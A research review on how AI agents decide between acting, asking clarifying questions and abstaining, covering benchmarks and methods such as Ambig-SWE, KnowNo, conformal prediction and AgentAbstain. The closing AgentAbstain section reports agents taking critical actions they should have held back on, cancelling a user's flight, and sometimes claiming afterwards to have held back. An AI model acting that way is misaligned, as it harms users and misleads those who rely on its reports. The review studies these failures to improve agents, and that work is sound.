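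Agents seem to respond less to the harm an action could do than to how clearly their instructions identify its target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests three widely used coding agents, OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, on 69 families of software deployment and operations tasks, with instructions of varying clarity. Most actions on the wrong target came from instructions that left the target unclear, and cues about how far the damage could spread had a weak effect.

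### Shortened bug reports

An experiment on whether agents notice missing information needs both complete and incomplete requests. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten all 500 reports in SWE-bench Verified, mostly by removing code, error messages and other specifics. They gave agents either the original or the shortened version and told them that they could question a simulated user. They used three sets of instructions to encourage questions to different degrees, from telling agents only that they could ask if anything was unclear to telling them that asking was critical to success.

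Each cell gives the percentage of reports on which the agent asked a question, first for shortened reports and then for complete ones.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
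| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Only the two Claude Sonnet models distinguished complete reports from shortened ones well under any instructions. Llama asked about both equally often, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it fixes bugs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. The same sentence of encouragement made Claude Sonnet 4 ask more and DeepSeek ask less, so a developer can't assume a prompt tuned for one model will suit another.

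Even the best of these results may overstate performance in ordinary use. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally incomplete bug reports contain more code, error messages and links than the versions GPT-4o wrote, so their gaps are probably less obvious. On the other hand, the test counted only questions asked in the first three turns, and an agent may discover a gap much later.

In a separate experiment, the agents had to ask a simulated user questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many shortened reports as complete ones, and Llama solved 54% as many. Some of this recovery came from help with the work rather than a clearer goal, because the simulated user could also tell them which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks where it got that information and 38% of the others.

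Asking more questions didn't guarantee a better result. Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of 6.0 questions and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but they got about the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Exploring first takes one run and removes questions that the agent can answer from its environment.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

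Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, use one agent to edit the code and another to follow the history of the run and look for missing information. On shortened reports from SWE-bench Verified, the two agents solved 69.4% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. This 8.2-point gap is larger than the 2.2 to 6.0 points of variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured between runs on the same benchmark.

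According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the revised version of the paper, the same model solved 54.8% of the shortened reports when it couldn't ask and 70.4% of the complete ones. The pair asked about 68.8% of the tasks and solved 66.0% of those. It solved 76.9% of the rest, while the model that couldn't ask solved 77.6% of those same tasks. These figures imply that the model that couldn't ask solved only about 44% of the tasks on which the pair did ask, so asking added roughly 21 percentage points there. The pair lost almost nothing by not asking about the rest. But the pair received only shortened reports, so the result doesn't show how often the second agent would interrupt a user whose request was complete.

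The pair asked 42% of its questions early in the run and 43% in the middle, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had usually done much of the work. A check for ambiguity before the first action would miss any gap that only becomes visible in the code. With the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4% of the tasks, but it asked questions on 87% of them and asked the user an average of 8.7 questions, compared with 3.1 for Claude.

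The second agent still relies on a model to recognize what is missing. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach often misses necessary questions, and proposes searching broadly for possible questions, then checking more strictly which ones to ask. The paper compares the two methods on ClarifyCodeBench, the set of programming problems with deleted details, along with ClarifyGPT, which asks a question when sampled programs behave differently. With at most five questions per problem, CONTRA had the highest F1 with all four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

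## Deciding when to act, ask or abstain

Whether an agent should interrupt its user depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much a question would burden the user, and whether the reply would help. A list of unclear details, or a measure of how far ten plans differ, isn't enough to decide this. A 50% chance of misreading a request hardly matters if the user wants a draft they will edit anyway, but a 5% chance may be too high if the agent is about to delete the only copy of a file.

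### The simplest rule

Let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest interpretation, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong one, and $c$ the cost of a question. Assume that the user's reply settles the meaning and that the agent then does the task correctly. If the agent acts at once, its expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If it asks, it pays $c$. It should therefore ask when

$$(1-p)\,L > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

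If a wrong action has a loss of 10 and asking a question has a loss of 1, the agent should ask unless it is at least 90% sure. If the users who send request A split the same way as the ten plans, $p$ is 50%. Acting on the 30-day limit then has an expected loss of 5, so the agent should ask. The confidence threshold depends on the task, since a loss of 100 for a wrong action would raise it to 99% and a loss of 2 would lower it to 50%.

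The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but deleting too many log files is worse than deleting too few. Suppose the penalty is 10 for deleting a file the user wanted and 1 for leaving unwanted files behind.

| Action | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Delete files over 30 days old | 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2 |
| Delete files over 90 days old | 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Delete all but the newest file | 0.8 × 10 = 8.0 |
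| Ask the user | 1.0 |

The best action is now to delete the files over 90 days old and tell the user what remains, although only three of the ten plans did this. With voting, the agent would have used the 30-day limit, and with the simple rule it would have asked a question.

The agent can also abstain. Suppose abstaining has a loss of 3, for the user's trouble in finding another way to do the task, and every mistake again has a loss of 10. For request A, the expected loss is 5 for acting, 3 for abstaining and 1 for asking, so the agent should ask. For request B, where half of the programs have bugs, the expected loss is also 5 for acting, but it is 6 for asking because the user's reply doesn't fix the bugs. Here the agent should abstain or test its programs. This is why CLUES scores ambiguity and instability separately before it recommends an action.

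### Why sample shares are not the user's probabilities

In the rule, $p$ is the share of people sending this request, in this situation, who mean 30 days. The share of sampled plans that use a 30-day limit measures only how often the model picks that limit, which also depends on the temperature and on how much post-training has narrowed the model's outputs.

The difference can reverse the decision. In the variant of request A where the model chooses 30 days 99% of the time but only 60% of users mean it, an agent that trusted its samples would estimate the expected loss at 0.1 and act. The real figure is 4, so the agent should have asked. To learn the 60% figure, a developer needs records of what users meant, such as their replies to earlier questions or their later corrections.

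### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

With such records, the developer can check how well calibrated the agent is. If the interpretations it rated 99% likely were right only 60% of the time, the developer can replace 99% with 60% in the rule. Good calibration isn't enough, though, because an agent that reports 70% for every request and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports don't help identify which requests to ask about.

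Two other quantities describe the result of a threshold. Coverage is the share of requests on which the agent acts without asking or abstaining, and selective risk is the share of those actions that are wrong. With $s(x)$ for the agent's confidence on request $x$ and $\tau$ for the threshold,

$$\text{coverage} = P\big(s(x) \ge \tau\big), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P\big(\text{wrong} \mid s(x) \ge \tau\big).$$

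An agent that acts on 600 of 1,000 requests and gets 30 of those 600 wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 5%. Raising the threshold for acting normally lowers both, as happened in Mehta's HotpotQA experiment when three runs had to agree. Neither number means much alone, since an agent can get a selective risk near zero by acting only on the easiest requests.

### Conformal prediction

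Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from labelled examples, without assuming that the model's probabilities are right. It produces a set of options that contains the intended one with a chosen probability. With 100 calibration requests and a 10% error target, it works like this:

1. The developer collects 100 requests of the kind the agent will receive and records which option each user really wanted.
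2. The model assigns a probability to every option. The score for a request is 1 minus the probability of the option the user wanted, so a high score means that the model was surprised.
3. The developer sorts the 100 scores and takes the one at position $\lceil (100+1)(1-0.1) \rceil = \lceil 90.9 \rceil = 91$, counting from the smallest.
4. Suppose this score is 0.85. For a new request, the agent keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15.
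5. If one option remains, the agent acts on it. If several remain, it asks the user to choose.

When the three interpretations of request A have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, all three stay in the set, so the agent asks. When the probabilities are 92%, 7% and 1%, only the 30-day limit stays, so the agent acts.

If the new request comes from the same source as the other 100, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in the combined ranking. The set includes the right option if that score is among the lowest 91. The chance of this is 91/101, or 90.1%, so the chance of missing the right option is within the 10% target.

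The labels record what users meant, so the method can compensate for an overconfident model. If the model gave the intended option only a 1% probability on 15 of the 100 requests, the 91st score would be 0.99. The agent would then keep every option with a probability of at least 1% and ask about nearly every request. But if this happened on only 5 of the 100, those cases would fit within the permitted 10%, so the threshold could stay where it was and the agent would go on making these mistakes without asking.

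### KnowNo, a robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, has the model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among them in a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it assigns to the five answer letters serve as its confidence. For example, a robot might be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. If both options pass the conformal prediction threshold, the robot asks which one is meant.

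In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo with a target success rate of 85% ended up with the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, which adds options until their total probability passes a limit, needed help in 81% of trials to do equally well. A robot that never asked had the right plan in 62% of trials. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards some answer letters regardless of content, KnowNo still met its target but needed help in 86% of trials.

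A sampling baseline queried the model 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt and used the frequency of each option as its probability. It did well at some error targets, but in some cases none of the 20 samples picked the right option. That option's estimated probability was then zero, so the method couldn't improve beyond a certain point however much help it was allowed.

KnowNo guarantees a success rate only on average over all requests, so a 90% rate could consist of 99% on clear requests and 54% on ambiguous ones, if a fifth of the requests are ambiguous. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 examples, the true rate for a particular set varies by about 3 percentage points either way. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold so that the target would hold for 99% of calibration sets.

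In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, which breaks the assumption behind the ranking argument. KnowNo deals with this by scoring a whole sequence by the correct step with the lowest confidence, and *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later robot planner, uses the same kind of score. There is no similar fix for the assumptions that the user answers correctly, that the text describes the scene correctly, and that the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, although it had the right plan for 87%.

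### When the requests change

The ranking argument also fails if new requests differ from the calibration requests. If a developer calibrates an agent on requests from office workers, who mostly mean 30 days, the guarantee doesn't cover system administrators, who mostly mean 90. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested such a change on a method that filters false claims out of a model's answers. When the calibration claims came from a different source, the share of correct output could fall below the target, especially when the target was high.

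*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompts. The method needs enough prompts from the new setting to estimate the change, but not their correct answers. It can't help if the prompts stay the same and only their meaning changes. Reweighting also fails when social pressure shifts the model's scores but the question stays the same, as studied in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026). Calibrating separately for each group of questions left three of the four models below their target.

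Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, tested KnowNo and two related methods on harder requests. Each of AmbiK's 1,000 pairs gives a kitchen task in a clear and an ambiguous version. In one pair, a robot has to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug", and the kitchen also has a glass mug. The robot should ask about preferences like this one, which make up 42% of the pairs. In the rest, common sense should normally tell it what to do, for example to use a toaster for toast. The researchers calibrated the methods on 100 tasks and tested them on 800, using four models from 2024 or earlier.

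Most combinations of method and model either hardly ever asked for help or nearly always did, whatever the type of task. With GPT-4, KnowNo produced a larger set of options for the ambiguous version of a task than for the unambiguous version in only 16% of pairs. The best result for any method and model was 44%. Ivanova and colleagues write that only one method reached 10%, but their table contradicts this. In most cases, having the model give one option and label it "certain" or "uncertain" captured the user's intention more often than the conformal methods did.

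These results are consistent with the conformal guarantee, which covers the success rate but not the ability to tell clear requests from ambiguous ones. A robot can reach a 90% target by asking about everything. To ask selectively, it needs a model whose probabilities already differ between clear and ambiguous requests.

### What a question is worth

The simple rule assumes that one reply settles everything. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general form from decision theory. With $b(\theta)$ for the agent's probability that the user has intention $\theta$, and $U(\theta,a)$ for the benefit of action $a$ to that user, the value of acting now is

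$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

If the agent asks question $q$ and hears reply $y$, its probabilities change to $b_y$, and it can choose again. The value of the question is the average improvement,

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b),$$

and the agent asks if this is more than $c$. If the reply always reveals the intention and every mistake costs $L$, the formula reduces to $(1-p)L$. If no reply would change the agent's action, the value is zero. This is the case in the folder with one file aged 5 days and one aged 200, where every interpretation of "old" deletes the same file.

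In Dong and colleagues' system, the model states a probability for each intention, predicts how a user with that intention would reply, and then re-estimates the probabilities. They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning. However, the animals and diseases came from fixed lists, so the agent never had to handle an intention it hadn't considered. The probabilities also come from the model, not from users.

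Acting can be better than asking when the user can correct a mistake. If the agent moves the log files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, the loss from a wrong guess is only the effort of correcting it, say 1.5. The expected loss for request A is then 0.75, which is less than the loss from asking, provided the user notices the mistake in time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that simulates both the user's reply to a question and the correction the user might make after an action. On question answering where corrections took little effort, REVOIR often estimated that asking had no advantage over acting and being corrected.

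REVOIR also did well on household tasks where the user had unstated preferences, satisfying 56% to 59% of those preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised their reasoning effort, so more reasoning doesn't by itself make an agent more careful about what the user meant.

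People seem to make similar trade-offs. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), participants chose how to answer someone whose purpose was unclear. They asked for clarification more often when they were uncertain and there were many possible answers. When there were only a few, they tended to list them all. An agent that answers questions can also list a few possible answers, but one that deletes files can't carry out every interpretation.

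A question's value is hard to establish when people have to judge it afterwards. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this by turning each task into an optimization problem in which only a simulated operator knows some of the facts. A solver then computes exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. The burden of an interruption is harder to measure. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research on human attention that found this burden depends on the interruption's timing, so $c$ may change during a long task.

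### Choosing the question that best splits the plans

Candidate plans can also help an agent choose what to ask. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, look for the question whose answer would rule out the most plans on average. Suppose that $N$ plans are equally likely, and that $N_a$ of them fit answer $a$. The entropy is $\ln N$ before the reply and $\ln N_a$ after it, so the expected information gain is

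$$\text{EIG}(q) = \ln N - \sum_a \frac{N_a}{N}\ln N_a = -\sum_a \frac{N_a}{N}\ln\frac{N_a}{N}.$$

For a yes-or-no question, this is largest when half of the plans fit each answer. The table shows the formula's results for the ten plans for request A, along with the value of each question if any mistake carries a penalty of 10.

| Question | How it splits the plans | Information gain | Reduction in expected loss |
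|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you mean over 30 days?" | 5, 5 | 0.69 | 3 |
| "Do you mean over 90 days?" | 3, 7 | 0.61 | 3 |
| "Should I keep only the newest?" | 2, 8 | 0.50 | 2 |
| "Which of these three do you mean?" | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 5 |

The two measures mostly agree here, but the first two questions have the same value despite their different information gains. The measures can also disagree completely. If every interpretation meant deleting the same file, an agent that chose questions by information gain would still ask about "old".

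Kobalczyk and colleagues had a model sample solutions, write five candidate questions, work out how each solution would answer each question, and ask the question with the largest information gain. They tested this on a guessing game with 15 animals, using 20 sampled animals to evaluate each question. This method found the right animal sooner than letting the model pick a question directly. Giving every sampled animal equal weight worked much better than weighting them by the model's own probabilities, which is further evidence that those probabilities are a poor guide to what someone has in mind. But equal weights suited this test because the researchers had picked the animals arbitrarily, and real users' intentions are seldom spread so evenly.

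A second experiment used 48 programming tasks from each of two benchmarks. Each question was a test input, and the reply was the correct output. The system could run every candidate program to see what it would output. More of the model's programs passed the hidden tests after four questions chosen this way than after four questions the model wrote directly, although the advantage was smaller for stronger models. Such questions can also help with request B, because the right output for a well-chosen input exposes a bug, but the user then has to do some of the debugging. The method doesn't decide whether to ask or when to stop.

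### Training a model to ask useful questions

Sampling plans and simulating replies before every question takes many model calls. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead train a small model, the clarifier, to ask good questions directly. Its reward is the change in how probable the user's true goal looks after the exchange. With $G^*$ for the goal, written as $\ell$ tokens, $x$ for the conversation so far, $Q$ for the question and $A$ for the reply,

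$$R = \frac{1}{\ell}\Big[\ln P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \ln P(G^* \mid x)\Big].$$

The clarifier gets zero reward for staying silent and can get a negative reward for a question that only distracts, so it also learns when not to ask. During training, the simulated user revealed information only in reply to specific questions. Otherwise, a vague question like "can you tell me more?" would have earned a high reward.

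Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on simulated customer service for a shop, then tested it with five different agents on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. An untrained clarifier with 8 billion parameters asked about twice as many questions and slightly lowered the average. When the researchers raised the limit on questions, success climbed from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell.

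One of the agents solved 18% of the tasks when it received the user's complete intentions at the start and 15.4% when it didn't, so unclear goals caused only a small part of its failures. The trained clarifier achieved nearly all of that improvement, raising the success rate to 17.8%. Computing the reward requires knowing the user's true goal, which is readily available in a simulation but rarely in records of real conversations.

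### How many questions to ask

A decision rule only helps if the agent follows it. In the text-to-SQL experiments by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 often left planned questions unasked. When the software made it either ask or explicitly drop each planned question, it dropped a question in under 5% of the tasks. Evidently, when it had to decide, it still considered most of the questions it had been skipping relevant, rather than already answered by earlier replies.

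They also told the agent how many questions to ask. Its query was right 64.9% of the time with two questions and 88.9% with a limit of ten. At the higher limit it asked 9.5 questions on average, of which 4.8 concerned an annotated ambiguity, 2.9 concerned details that didn't matter, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. The roughly 7.5 extra questions raised the chance of success by 24 percentage points, so by the simple rule they are worthwhile only if a wrong query is more than about 31 times as bad as a question. They are not worthwhile if the loss is 10 for a wrong query and 1 for a question.

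Asking about more ambiguities does not necessarily produce more correct results. On the larger of two database benchmarks, an agent asked about 68.6% of ambiguities when it could decide freely and 84.6% when it had to account for every planned question, but the share of correct queries was 67.1% in both cases. An agent that does not ask may still guess right. In 40.4% of its runs on the smaller benchmark, the agent that decided freely left at least one ambiguity unresolved but still produced a correct query.

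### Letting the model decide from its own samples

Belief-augmented generation (BAG), the method in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, gives the model the samples themselves instead of reducing them to numbers, as all the rules above do. The model answers a question ten times, then reads the answers and chooses what to do. It is instructed to answer if the samples largely agree, ask if they address different interpretations, and abstain if they contain conflicting facts. If it asks, it can sample again after the reply and then abstain.

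The experiment used 1,832 AmbigQA questions, six models and a simulated user with one interpretation in mind. By default, the models asked or abstained on about 3% of the questions. With the best of three prompts for each model, BAG raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points. This figure excludes questions on which a model abstained, so it measures selective risk and can improve simply because the model answers fewer questions. For the two Qwen models, the gain came mainly from abstention.

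The table groups the questions by what the model decided to do after reading its samples. For each group, it gives the accuracy of ordinary direct answers and the share of questions that people had labelled as ambiguous.

| Model and measure | Answered | Asked | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, accuracy of a direct answer | 69% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen3-14B, share ambiguous | 54% | 61% | 54% |
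| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy of a direct answer | 67% | 34% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, share ambiguous | 54% | 64% | 45% |

The models were good at recognizing questions they would get wrong, but much worse at telling which of those were ambiguous. Gemini did better at this when it chose from the wording of the question alone, and 77% of the questions it then asked about were ambiguous. Reading the samples may have made ambiguity harder to identify because a model can usually invent an interpretation to explain a made-up fact.

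Asking also helps only if the model knows the answer to the clarified question. After the user replied, the entropy of Gemini's answers fell by 54%, but the entropy of OLMo3-7B's answers fell by only 1.7%. Under one of the prompts in *What Is a Clarification?*, the model should ask only if the user can settle the matter by saying what they meant, without having to know the answer themselves.

### How well agents hold back

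AgentAbstain, a benchmark from Liu and colleagues, tests whether agents act and hold back at the right times. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, where agents can send emails, delete files or transfer money. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the environment, and an agent that always acts or never acts gets no pairs right. A program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether its final message refused or asked for clarification.

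The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should do, but held back correctly on only 59.1% of those they shouldn't. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it held back correctly more often (79.0% of cases, compared with 65.4%) and acted correctly less often (76.5%, compared with 90.5%). When the request lacked a necessary detail, the models got between 34% and 69% of the pairs right.

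When a pair of tasks included one that a model should complete and one that it should hold back on, models that completed the first were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second. The models were also no more cautious when more was at stake. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something in the environment and on 61.8% of those that only asked for information, whereas any rule that takes losses into account would make the first figure higher.

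AgentAbstain counts both refusing and asking as holding back, so it doesn't test whether an agent can choose between them. It does separate the ways agents fail. In 19.7% of the runs where they should have held back, agents went ahead without comment. In another 17.8%, they took no critical action but never told the user why. In 2.6%, they took the action and then either claimed to have held back or noticed the problem too late. On one task, seven models cancelled the user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.
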